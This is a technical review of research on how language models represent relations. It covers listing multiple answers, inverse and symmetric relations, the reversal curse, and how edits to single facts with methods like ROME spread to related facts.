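
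Other results also suggest that the limit is mild for language models. *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that even a random output matrix allows accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. A toy network described in a forum post, *neural networks learn bloom filters*, learned to spread its probability almost evenly over arbitrary sets of tokens, with a vocabulary much larger than its width. When it made one of its rare mistakes, it usually added one extra token to the set.

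A model may still fail to learn what it could express. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) reports that a table of rank 2,560 fits the next-token frequencies in a sample of text well, and more closely than a trained model with 2,560 coordinates does. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, offer a possible reason. In training, the error signal starts with one number per token and passes back through the output layer, which compresses it to d numbers. In the five model families they measured, this compression removed 95–99% of the signal's size. They also trained a model with 576 coordinates on texts that each repeat a single symbol. Two coordinates would be enough for this task, but with 131,072 symbols the model failed to learn it properly at any learning rate they tried.

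### How models list three answers

In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied how models answer one-to-many questions. They asked the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. Every subject had at least three correct objects.

| Task | Subjects | Llama, all three correct | Mistral, all three correct |
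|---|---|---|---|
| Cities in a country | 168 | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Songs by an artist | 2,077 | 12.6% | 9.9% |
| Films with an actor | 8,790 | 14.6% | 11.0% |

Yan and Jia kept only the cases where all three answers were correct and examined the last token's vector just before each answer. They passed the output of each attention and feed-forward part through the output layer to see which tokens it made more likely. In the middle layers, attention mainly added the subject's name, although Merullo and colleagues had linked this step to one-to-one relations. From the middle layers onwards, the feed-forward parts raised the scores of all three answers, including those the model had already given. From about layer 28 of 32, attention lowered the scores of the earlier answers, and the feed-forward parts lowered them further.

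Two interventions support this account. In the first, Yan and Jia added noise to the tokens of either the subject or the earlier answers, then restored the original output of one part of the model at a time. Restoring the most important parts raised the probability of the right next answer by about 0.55 or more in both cases, so the model depends on the earlier answers as well as the subject.

In the second, they stopped the last token from attending to chosen tokens and measured how the feed-forward outputs changed. When the last token could not attend to the subject, these outputs promoted the answers less, so the promotion depends on the particular subject and is not merely a preference for, say, all city names. When it could not attend to the earlier answers, the late layers suppressed those answers less. They also promoted the remaining answers less, which Yan and Jia had not expected.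 Having "Beijing" as an earlier answer apparently helps the model to recall "Shanghai" as well as to avoid repeating "Beijing".

Yan and Jia also broke down the attention output by the token it came from. In the late layers, the output from an earlier answer lowered that answer's own score, which is the most direct evidence of suppression. Promotion and suppression may not be fully separate steps, however, since heads that often promoted answers also tended to suppress them often.

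Yan and Jia tracked only the three answers that the model went on to give, so their evidence doesn't establish that it promotes "all" answers. A country's other cities may or may not receive the same boost. Still, the second and third answers rise before the model has given the first, which is notable. The study used one prompt wording per model and task, and it couldn't distinguish recalling an answer from amplifying one that earlier layers had already recalled.

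### Why a list is easier than a set

When a model lists several answers, only one token has to rank first at each step. Godey and Artzi prove that two coordinates are enough to rank any token first, with a probability as close as desired to the correct value, whatever the vocabulary size. Each answer also becomes part of the text, so the model computes a new final vector for the next step.

Here is how promotion and suppression could produce Llama's list of Chinese cities. The scores are invented, and the percentages leave out all other tokens. Each time the model gives an answer, suppression lowers that answer's score by 6.

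| Step | Beijing | Shanghai | Guangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 5 (66.5%) | 4 (24.5%) | 3 (9.0%) |
| Second answer | −1 (0.5%) | 4 (72.7%) | 3 (26.8%) |
| Third answer | −1 (1.8%) | −2 (0.7%) | 3 (97.6%) |

The method works even for a pair that no single vector can rank first. On the square of Polish cities, promoting Warsaw with strength 5 and Wrocław with strength 4 gives

5·(1, 0) + 4·(−1, 0) = (1, 0)

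The two promotions nearly cancel, so Warsaw ranks first and Wrocław last. After the model outputs "Warsaw", subtracting 6·(1, 0) gives (−5, 0), and Wrocław ranks first. The list is correct even though Wrocław ranked below both wrong answers at the first step.

Suppression can cause problems when answers begin with the same token. After the model has answered "San Francisco", lowering the score of "San" would also make "San Diego" less likely, unless the model can distinguish the two names in some other way.

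### Three kinds of failure

A model that gives only some of the correct answers may not have stored the rest. This seems likely for obscure actors and musicians, and Yan and Jia mention such subjects as one possible cause of the low scores for songs and films. A list of three songs doesn't show that the model has stored only three if the prompt asked for three. Asking for more answers, or about a particular one the model left out, is a better test, although a model can answer a yes-or-no question correctly by guessing.

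Alternatively, the model may have stored several answers but rank one far above the others. In the invented example, Guangzhou has a probability of only 9% at the first step, so a researcher who looks only at the top token would miss it. A list reveals it because suppression removes the competitors. An uneven distribution isn't necessarily a defect. Language models learn to predict text, so if people mention Beijing more often than Guangzhou, a well-trained model should usually rank Beijing higher. Whether an answer is missing or just ranked low matters for editing, because adding a new object is a different task from raising the probability of one the model already stores.

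The third possibility is that the answer is correct but the test doesn't list it. Yan and Jia required an exact match, so "Mission: Impossible" counted as wrong for an actor whose list contained "Mission: Impossible - Fallout". Some of their data was also less current than the models' training data, though they extended the song lists to make them more current. Because all three answers must be correct, one such error fails the whole question. If each answer had the same independent chance of being marked correct, Llama's 12.6% for songs would correspond to about 50% per answer, and its 72.6% for cities to about 90%. Yan and Jia don't report how much each cause contributed, so we can't tell from the scores how many songs or films the models have learned.

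Faithfulness scores have a similar weakness. If an affine map ranks "Shanghai" just ahead of "Beijing" for first place and the full model ranks them the other way round, the map counts as unfaithful. For one-to-many relations, checking how many of the model's top answers the map also ranks highly is more informative than comparing only the top tokens.

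## Symmetric and inverse relations

If the same fixed offset leads from x to y and from y back to x, it must be close to zero. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether vectors taken from a language model have a similar limit by combining a mapping and its inverse into one task. For example, the model has to switch the case of whichever letter it gets, so the right answer to the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →" is "d".

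### Swapping x and y with a single vector

A task vector is the model's internal vector at the last arrow of such a prompt. Dong and colleagues inserted it at the arrow of a new prompt without examples, such as "D →". They argue that it acts like one worked example that blends those in the original prompt. In the simplified transformers they analyse, one example with input p and output q makes the model multiply a new input by the matrix W = qpᵀ. This matrix has rank one because it maps every x to (p·x)q, a multiple of q.

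A rank-one matrix can swap two non-zero vectors x and y only if x = y or x = −y. If y = Wx and x = Wy, both vectors are multiples of q, so y = cx for some number c. Then

x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x

so c is either 1 or −1. Both cases are possible, since the matrix xxᵀ/(x·x) maps x to itself and its negative swaps x and −x.

The table shows accuracies for Llama 7B, with ten examples in each original prompt.

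| Task | Task vector, one way | Task vector, other way | Ten examples, both ways mixed | Task vector, both ways mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and capitals | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| "Go" and "going" | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| English and Spanish | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
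| Present and past tense | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The clearest result is for letter case, where the model made no mistakes with examples in the prompt, but with the task vector could find only the right letter and not the right case. Several of the other mixed tasks are hard even with examples. Llama scored at least 0.82 on French in each direction separately but only 0.54 when the prompt mixed the directions, and its score on the past tense fell from at least 0.98 to 0.52. The task vector's low scores on these tasks may therefore have little to do with the vector.

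Dong and colleagues take the results as confirmation that task vectors can only express rank-one matrices, with copying as the case x = y and antonyms as x = −y. But the same limit would rule out tasks that the vectors handle well. If every output is a multiple of q, only two different tokens can ever rank first, one for positive multiples and one for negative ones, yet a task vector capitalized letters with 91% accuracy. A transformer layer also adds its output to the existing vector, so the operation is closer to x + Wx than to Wx, and this can swap letter case. Suppose each lower-case letter has the vector l + q and its capital has l − q, where q has length 1 and is at right angles to every l. With W = −2qqᵀ,

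(l + q) + W(l + q) = l − q

and the same operation turns l − q back into l + q. The proof about rank-one matrices is correct, but it doesn't explain why Llama failed.

A more important difference may be that "give the opposite" is the same instruction for both words of a pair, whereas switching case means capitalizing some letters and lowercasing others. A vector blended from both kinds of example may not specify which to do. This explanation would fit the view that such vectors trigger a computation in later layers.

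Todd and colleagues' experiments left open whether an antonym vector could be an offset that works in only one direction. The antonym score of 73% is good evidence against this if the test words come equally from both sides of each pair, because such an offset couldn't get much more than half of them right.

Examples in the prompt partly compensate for the limits of a single task vector. On the mixed tasks, Llama 13B averaged 51% with a task vector and no examples, and 67% with four examples and no vector. When Dong and colleagues also inserted a different task vector at every arrow of the four-example prompts, the average rose to 73%.

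### The reversal curse

The reversal curse is a failure to learn the reverse of a fact from training text. Berglund and colleagues reported it in 2023, using facts about invented celebrities. A model that had learned "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'" typically couldn't name her when asked who directed the film.

People often summarize the reversal curse as a failure to infer "B is A" from "A is B". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this shorthand can mislead. The reverse of "A is the parent of B" is "B is the child of A", so a model that only swapped the names would be wrong.

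The reversal curse neither proves nor rules out that a model stores relations as offsets. If subjects and objects shared a space and "parent of" were the offset r, then −r would already represent "child of", so an offset should make reversal easier. But the model would still have to learn to use −r when the prompt contains "child", so it could store an offset and still fail. Other mechanisms can fail in the same way. A feed-forward neuron that responds to "Daphne Barrington" plus "director of" and adds the film's title doesn't help when the question starts from the film. Neither does an affine map from a middle layer to the output.

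Training on many more facts doesn't help much either. In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) trained T5 and Llama 2 models on 46 million facts from the public database Wikidata. They then asked the models for 1,050 facts that were missing from the data but were the reverse of facts in it, covering seven pairs of inverse relations. The models got steadily better at recalling the original facts but improved little on the reverse ones.

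### Training direction, retrieval or representation

Researchers have proposed three kinds of explanation. The most direct is that next-token prediction trains a model to produce B after A, but not A after B.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated this effect from ignorance of what the relation words mean. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented people. Most of the text gave relations in both forms, such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A", but for some people it gave only the first. The researchers could then ask two different questions about those people:

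| Question | Answer | Relation word | Order of the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the son of A? | B | inverse | same as in training |
| Who is the father of B? | A | same | reversed |

At best, the models answered more than 95% of the first kind of question correctly, so they had learned that "son" is the inverse of "father". They did far worse when the order of the names was reversed, even though the relation word was familiar. Symmetric relations such as "friend" showed the same gap. The gap almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders. It was also absent in a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked words using the text on both sides.

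These results support the explanation based on training direction, at least in small models with artificial text. Zhu and colleagues also continued training the pretrained GPT-2 small on their data. Its accuracy at applying the rules to new people rose from below 10% to about 99%. But those prompts stated the original fact, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could recall reversed facts.

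Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for the training signal that makes reversal possible. They taught models most facts in both directions, then tested them on the reverse of facts that had appeared in only one. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored close to zero. The paper compared them with models trained by two methods that hide some of the words. One was the standard training of BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, and the other gave a next-token model a sentence with gaps, followed by the complete sentence to predict. The table shows accuracy on the reversed facts.

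| Facts | Model that reads both ways | Next-token model with gaps | Either method, first name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols, trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that a model that reads the text in both directions must still be trained to predict the name it will later have to produce.

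A second explanation is that the model has stored the reverse fact but can't retrieve it. Kim and colleagues cite work by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which models that couldn't produce the reverse answer could still choose it from several options. But if "Daphne Barrington" is among the options, the model could also find the answer by recalling her film and comparing it with the one in the question, which requires only the original fact.

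The third explanation concerns how models represent entities and relations. Wang and Sun proposed in 2025 that models represent the same concept inconsistently and mix it up with others. Coda-Forno and colleagues found no sign that training with gaps creates a single representation for both directions. Feed-forward activity at the point where the model gives its answer differed widely between a fact and its reverse. A linear classifier also couldn't reliably distinguish these differences from the differences between other facts. Both results suggest separate entries for the two directions, but they don't rule out a matrix that links subjects and objects, because reversing such a matrix needn't change the model's state by the same vector for every fact.

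### Opposite relation vectors are not enough

A mathematical example shows that the reversal curse can occur even when the relation vectors have the right geometry. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer in which the vector for "wife" is exactly the negative of the vector for "husband". The model adds the person's vector to the relation's, multiplies the sum by a matrix and scores each name. If the model is trained only on facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob", it gives all the women the same score when asked for Bob's wife.

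A simplified version with one couple and no relation vectors shows why. The numbers are the weights from the name in the question to the name in the answer:

| | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "Alice" | 0 | x |
| Answer "Bob" | 1 | 0 |

The training fact requires the 1, and the reverse fact requires a positive x. In Ma and colleagues' setting, gradient descent favours weights with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values), which tends to be small for low-rank matrices. Here the nuclear norm equals 1 + |x|, so x stays at 0.

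Ma and colleagues propose adding sentences that link each name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". If these change the two zeros to ones, the norm for x ≤ 1 becomes

√(4 + (1 − x)²)

which is smallest at x = 1. The model therefore learns the reverse link although no training sentence states it.

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on facts about 100 invented couples. When they trained it on the original facts alone, its accuracy on the reversed questions was about zero, and adding simple sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't help. Accuracy reached about 50% when they instead used sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each original fact six times. They got similar results with parents and children.

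The longer sentence adds no new fact, but it trains the model to answer a question about a wife with "Alice". The success therefore fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that the model has to be trained to predict the name. The longer sentence also allows a shortcut, since a model can predict it correctly by copying the name after "wife of", and would then answer that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy depended on the length of the names too, and was almost 100% for one-token names and about 10% for three-token names.

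### One thousand synthetic families

Kim and colleagues argue that the geometry of the representations is the decisive factor. They generated 1,000 families of ten people and described them using eight relations: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. Each family has two older couples and a third couple formed by the son of one and the daughter of the other. Each of the three couples has one son and one daughter.

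A complete family has 36 facts. For half the families, Kim and colleagues left out the 12 facts about fathers and mothers and tested whether the models could infer them. For example, the text might state that Jacob's son is Dalton but not that Dalton's father is Jacob. The models could learn how the relations fit together from the complete families. Each family's facts appeared in 1,000 different orders, for a total of about 318 million tokens.

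The team trained 27 transformers with 206 million parameters each, using nine strengths of weight decay and three random starting points for each. Weight decay continually shrinks a model's weights during training, which discourages it from memorizing each fact separately. All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly, but those with weight decay below 1.0 did poorly on the missing facts. At higher settings, some models inferred nearly all of the missing facts, while others still failed.

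Kim and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is not inherent in transformers, but their test is easier than the original in some ways. The complete families gave the models thousands of examples of each relation together with its inverse. A shared family name also narrowed every answer to ten people, and a missing father could be inferred in more than one way. For instance, if Jamie's son is Dalton and her husband is Jacob, then Dalton's father is Jacob.

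The team tried three kinds of probe to find out how the successful models represented the relations. They fitted each probe on 125 complete families and tested it on another 125. Guessing within the family would be right a third of the time.

| Probe | What it predicts | How they fitted it | Result in successful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine map | final vector ≈ βWs + b | average Jacobian of ten facts per relation | around or below one third |
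| Translation | o ≈ s + r, within one layer | average difference between object and subject | near zero, except for husband and wife |
| Bilinear form | sᵀMo ≈ 1 if true, 0 if false, within one layer | regression on all pairs of 1,250 people | above 95% in the middle layers |

A matrix with about 800,000 entries might have learned the relations itself instead of finding them in the model. The models that failed are an important control for this because they showed no bilinear structure. Some of these models had accurate affine maps for individual relations, which agrees with the earlier prediction that a good map to the output needn't help with the reverse question.

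The comparison between probes is less conclusive. The bilinear matrices came from a regression on every pair of people, while the affine maps came from derivatives at ten examples. Using up to 500 examples didn't improve the affine maps, but Kim and colleagues didn't fit an affine map by regression within a single layer. Such a map could in principle work here, since each person in these families has at most one correct object for each relation.

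The success of transposed matrices and matrix products also supports the bilinear account. But Kim and colleagues tried transposes only for husband and wife and for brother and sister, not for the parent–child relations, which the models had to infer. Parent–child relations have more complicated inverses, because a father can have a son and a daughter, and "son" also links a mother to her child.

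### Why an offset works for husband and wife

Translation was accurate for husband and wife in the successful models. These two relations are inverses of each other. If Emily's husband is Curtis, then Curtis's wife is Emily, but Emily is not Curtis's husband. Kim and colleagues describe this as a symmetric relation, which would conflict with the proof that a translation can't represent marriage. The relation "is married to" is symmetric, but it isn't one of the eight relations.

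Opposite offsets of any length can represent such a pair, so the result is consistent with the limits of translation.

Those limits also help explain why the same models lacked good offsets for sons and daughters. Emily and Curtis have the same son. If adding one offset to either parent's vector gave the son's vector with an error of at most ε, the parents' vectors would lie within 2ε of each other, and a "husband" offset with the same error bound would be at most 3ε long. A long offset between spouses therefore prevents an accurate offset from parents to sons. The same argument applies to the "father" and "mother" offsets, because a brother and sister share both parents.

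This doesn't explain the failure for brothers and sisters. In these families, each girl has one brother and he has one sister, so the two relations are one-to-one inverses, like husband and wife. Opposite offsets could represent them, but the probe's accuracy was near zero. Evidently, training doesn't always produce a translation even when one could represent the relation.

### Whether an edit reaches the reverse fact

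Kim and colleagues also changed facts in the trained models. They replaced a woman's husband with someone else from the same family, adjusting only the output weights of one feed-forward layer until the model gave the new answer. They made 50 such edits per model and repeated each one separately at all 12 layers. Then they checked whether the model also named the woman as the new husband's wife, him as her children's father, and the children as his son and daughter.

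Nearly all the edits changed the target fact as intended in both kinds of model. In models with bilinear structure, the change usually spread to the related facts too, and unrelated facts remained more accurate than in the other models. In the other models, the change hardly spread at all, which is also a common problem when researchers edit pretrained models.

Across models, the accuracy of the best bilinear probe closely predicted how well edits spread, with a linear fit accounting for about 94% of the variation (R² = 0.939). But a high R² is expected if the models fall into two groups that differ on both measures. Anything else that distinguishes the groups, such as their accuracy on the missing facts, might then predict the spread of edits about as well. Kim and colleagues didn't alter the bilinear structure directly to see whether edits would stop spreading, so the evidence is correlational.

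The layers don't match exactly either. Edits spread best from layers 1 to 4, while the bilinear probe worked best in layers 6 to 9. Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit has to change the representation while the model is still building it. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it.

The test also assumes that a mother's husband is always her children's father. This is true in the synthetic families, so a model that has learned their rules should change the father when an edit changes the husband. In real life, a woman's new husband doesn't become her children's biological father. An edit that follows the training data's rules can therefore introduce false facts when those rules have exceptions.

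The study's other main limits are that it used small models and clean, artificial text. Kim and colleagues think large pretrained models are unlikely to represent all their knowledge with a single geometry.

### Pretrained models and relations that branch

More recent experiments with pretrained models show that the reversal curse persists under ordinary training but depends on how the text presents the facts. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) fine-tuned four Gemma and Qwen models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on facts from Wikidata, with new names for about 512 people per relation type. They held out facts that followed from the others and checked whether the model ranked the right name first.

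The experiment compared two ways of writing a chain of two facts. The ordinary version names the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The compressed version leaves that person out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". In both cases, the training text also included single facts.

| Held-out facts | Middle person named | Middle person left out |
|---|---|---|
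| Successor and predecessor | about 1% | 45% |
| A parent's parent is a grandparent | about 1% | 73% |
| Parent and child | failed | failed |

The improvement for successors and predecessors is notable because the training text never used the held-out fact, even as one step of a chain. The sentence about Alice's husband's wife, by contrast, includes the step from the husband back to Alice.

Detkov and Thomson explain the benefit with a linear model in which a relation multiplies the subject's vector x by a matrix M, and an output matrix U produces the answer from Mx. If training uses only single facts, M can change to GM and U to UG⁻¹, for any invertible G, without affecting any prediction. Mx therefore need not resemble the vector that the object has when it is a subject. A compressed chain applies the second relation's matrix directly to Mx, which encourages the two vectors to match. If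 they match, multiplying by the "predecessor" and "successor" matrices in turn must return each person's vector to itself, so the product of the two matrices is the identity matrix. This agrees with the earlier conclusion that an affine map can answer the reverse question only if subjects and objects share a space.

The parent-child relation is harder because it branches. Parents in the Wikidata sample have 2.5 children on average, so going from a person to a parent and then to a child often leads to a sibling. Detkov and Thomson tested this by training small transformers on artificial family trees, using a method that hides the people in the middle. Accuracy on the held-out facts was 99% when every parent had one child. It fell to 63% when a tenth of parents had a second child, and to at most 3% when three quarters or more did.

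This may explain part of the success in Kim and colleagues' families, where "son" and "daughter" are separate relations with one answer each.

Neither way of writing the facts solves the problem in general. Detkov and Thomson also fine-tuned models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on thousands of more natural articles. The compressed version gave 81% on questions that combine two facts, compared with 0% for the ordinary version, but this result doesn't cover inverse relations. None of these experiments included the largest current models, so they don't show how often such models still fail on reversed facts.

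### Symmetry-aware training

Recognizing that a relation is symmetric is a different task from recalling a reversed fact. Yuan and Vlachos (2025), in *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives*, gave models pairs of sentences in which the second swapped the two names in the first. "Country A borders country B" implies its swapped version, whereas "Nibong LRT Station is part of LRT Singapore" contradicts its swapped version. The data contained 400,000 pairs from 14 relations.

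RoBERTa-Large, a model that reads text in both directions, scored 48.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. A version already trained to judge whether one sentence implies another reached 51.2%.

Yuan and Vlachos then retrained the model with a distance based on RotatE. If p is the vector for the original sentence, h the vector for the swapped one and l a vector for the label "implies" or "contradicts", the distance is

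d = 1 − cos(h, p ∘ l)

where p ∘ l is p after the transformation for that label, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Training reduces this distance for the correct label and increases it for the wrong one. An ordinary distance gives the same result when p and h trade places, while this one can depend on their order.

The retrained model and one with ordinary fine-tuning both reached 100%, but the symmetry-aware method needed fewer examples, 48 instead of 336, and did less damage to the model's existing abilities. Accuracy on a general test of sentence implication fell by 5.8%, compared with 11.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. A variant with a learned distance needed 400 examples and lost 21.5%, so the fixed distance appears to matter.

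The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the answer depends only on the relation and a model can pass by learning which of the 14 relations are symmetric. Replacing every name with a database code made no difference to the final scores.

Naming the relation between two people in a sentence is harder, and the evidence on it is difficult to interpret. *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (Efeoglu and Paschke, 2026) tested five models on 5,457 sentences, asking them to choose between a relation, its inverse and an unrelated option. On one of the two datasets, Llama 3.1 8B had an average F1 score of 25% in one direction and 67% in the other. Some of this gap may come from the labels. In one example, the expected relation from Aage to his father Niels Bohr is "child", but the definition supplied with that option would make Niels the child.

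Even a model that handles both tasks perfectly can show the reversal curse. It may label "Slovakia borders Poland" as following from "Poland borders Slovakia" when given both sentences, but still omit Poland when asked which countries border Slovakia.

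## What an edit to one fact changes

Knowledge editing changes a trained model so that it gives a new object for a chosen subject and relation, such as Kraków instead of Warsaw as the capital of Poland. It also provides evidence about recall, because the way a model stores a fact affects which other answers change with it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which later studies often use for comparison. ROME alters a single matrix, and its formula is simple enough that we can predict many of the side effects from it.

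### The rank-one update

Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix W of a feed-forward layer as a memory. Its input k is the activity of all the layer's neurons at one token, and its output v = Wk is the vector that the layer adds to that token's vector. They call k a key and v a value, so a key here is the whole pattern of activity, not one neuron's input weights.

The edit applies to a middle layer at the last token of the subject's name. This choice comes from an experiment with 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6.

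An edit takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts, and average the neuron activity at the name's last token. This gives the key k*.
2. Search by gradient descent for a value v* that makes the model answer with the new object when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A second term in the loss keeps the model's continuation of "Poland is a" roughly the same.
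3. Change W so that k* produces v*, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text. The added matrix has rank one, so its effect on any other key k is easy to calculate. If δ = v* − Wk*, then

Ŵk = Wk + c(k)·δ, where c(k) = k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*

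At this layer, the edit therefore adds some multiple of the same vector δ to every token. The multiple is 1 for the edited subject and should be close to 0 for everything else.

C helps keep c small for other keys. Suppose a layer has only two neurons and two keys, (2, 1) for Poland and (2, −1) for Portugal. With ordinary dot products, Portugal would get 3/5 of any change made to Poland. But here C has 8 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so c is 4/8 − 1/2 = 0 for Portugal and 4/8 + 1/2 = 1 for Poland. Using C gives less weight to what the two keys have in common. A real layer handles far more keys than it has neurons, so some overlap remains.

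In GPT-J, the overlap did limited harm to predictions about other subjects. Meng and colleagues inserted 2,000 false facts, one at a time. After each edit, they checked whether the new object was more probable than the old one. It was in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they rephrased the question. For other subjects where the old object was correct, it was more probable than the new one in 78.9% of cases, down from 83.0% before editing.

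### Which other answers should change

The key k* comes from the subject's name alone, so the edit adds nearly all of δ whenever the name appears, whether the question is about Poland's capital, currency or rivers. As predicted earlier, other answers about Poland should then change too, except where the relation's own matrix removes δ. On the selector account, an ideal δ would change only the "capital" part of Poland's vector, but the loss penalizes changes only to the continuation of "Poland is a".

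The vector δ seems to contain more than a preference for the new object. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports that the edited matrix can be used to identify the edited relation. Since ROME computes the key without the relation, this information presumably comes from δ.

The reverse prompt, "Kraków is the capital of", doesn't mention Poland, so no token in it produces Poland's key. Even if Kraków's key overlapped with Poland's, the edit would add a vector tuned to produce "Kraków", when the right answer is now "Poland". Meng and colleagues say that changing both directions takes two edits. A yes-or-no question such as "Is Kraków the capital of Poland?" does mention Poland, so it can produce Poland's key.

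When a relation has several objects, the loss rewards only the new one. Suppose a model gives a person's three known siblings probabilities of 50%, 30% and 19%, and a new one 1%. If an edit raises only the new sibling's score until that sibling has 95%, the others fall to about 2.5%, 1.5% and 1%. They keep their order, so the model might still list them after naming the new one. But δ can also lower their scores directly, and the loss does not prevent this.

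### Reverse questions

Xu and colleagues' BAKE benchmark tests edits in both directions. It has 4,694 false edits for one-to-one and one-to-many relations, and 3,184 for many-to-one and many-to-many relations. The reverse question has a single right answer in the first group, so it appears there both as an open question and as a yes-or-no question. In the second group, it appears only as a yes-or-no question.

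One edit makes Paris the capital of England instead of France. The open reverse question is "What is the capital of England?", and the expected answer is Paris. Xu and colleagues kept an edit only if the model had known the original reverse fact (here, that England's capital is London), so unedited models score zero on the reverse questions.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts and several layers, and AlphaEdit restricts updates to directions that should barely affect existing knowledge. WISE keeps edits in a separate memory. IKE leaves the model unchanged and puts the new fact and worked examples in the prompt.

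| Method | Edited question | Open reverse question | Yes-or-no, one-to-one and one-to-many | Yes-or-no, many-to-one and many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 96.4% | 0.3% | 9.4% | 13.4% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 0.2% | 34.9% | 44.7% |
| MEMIT | 97.7% | 0.2% | 28.9% | 34.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.5% | 0.9% | 30.2% | 40.5% |
| WISE | 98.6% | 4.1% | 41.2% | 50.0% |
| IKE | 98.0% | 51.8% | 76.8% | 74.0% |

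ROME's formula predicts both the near-zero scores for open questions and the much better result when the question includes the edited subject. However, the expected answer to every yes-or-no question is "yes", so an edit that merely made the model more likely to answer "yes" would also score well.

After most kinds of edit, the probability of the desired reverse answer stayed the same or fell, and the probability of the original answer hardly changed, so the open questions are not missing a partial success. With a few exceptions like IKE, the edits seem to leave the reverse fact unchanged rather than weaken it.

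BAKE can't show whether having several objects makes an edit harder to reverse, because it puts one-to-one and one-to-many relations in the same group. Its other group contains many-to-one and many-to-many relations. With ROME, Llama 3 did better on yes-or-no questions in this second group than in the first, but GPT-2 XL did worse (23.5%, compared with 31.9%). The groups also contain different relations, so the number of objects may not explain the gap in either model.

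### Replacing an object or adding one

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, distinguish between modifying a fact the model already holds and injecting one it lacks. For a relation with one object, such as date of birth, an injection supplies the missing object. For "sibling", it should add a person without removing the others. ROME uses the same calculation in both cases, so it cannot represent this difference.

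Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, RippleEdits, covers 54 relations. It includes 2,000 facts that had recently been added to Wikidata, 1,000 false edits about randomly chosen entities and 1,000 about popular ones. They counted only successful edits, and only test questions that relied on facts the model knew before the edit.

One test, called preservation, checks whether the model can still name an old object after a new one is added. The prompt is for an object other than the new one, as in "The award received by X which is not Y is", and any of the remaining objects counts as correct. GPT-2 XL edited with MEMIT passed 100% of these tests for popular entities but only 20% for random ones. This difference is consistent with the idea that well-known objects start with higher scores and are harder to displace. But there was only about one such question for every two edits, and Cohen and colleagues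 then excluded those the model couldn't answer before the edit. The test is also lenient, because a model could pass by naming one of a person's four siblings even if the edit had erased the other three.

Other tests check the consequences of an edit. The table gives averages for GPT-2 XL over the three sets of facts, with examples from an edit that adds a sibling for the musician Prince. MEND trains a second network to turn gradients into edits.

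| What should happen | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated facts about the subject stay the same | Prince's mother | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |
| Facts that follow logically change | the new sibling's siblings now include Prince | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| The new object works in a two-step question | the professions of Prince's siblings | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| The subject works as the middle step | the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |

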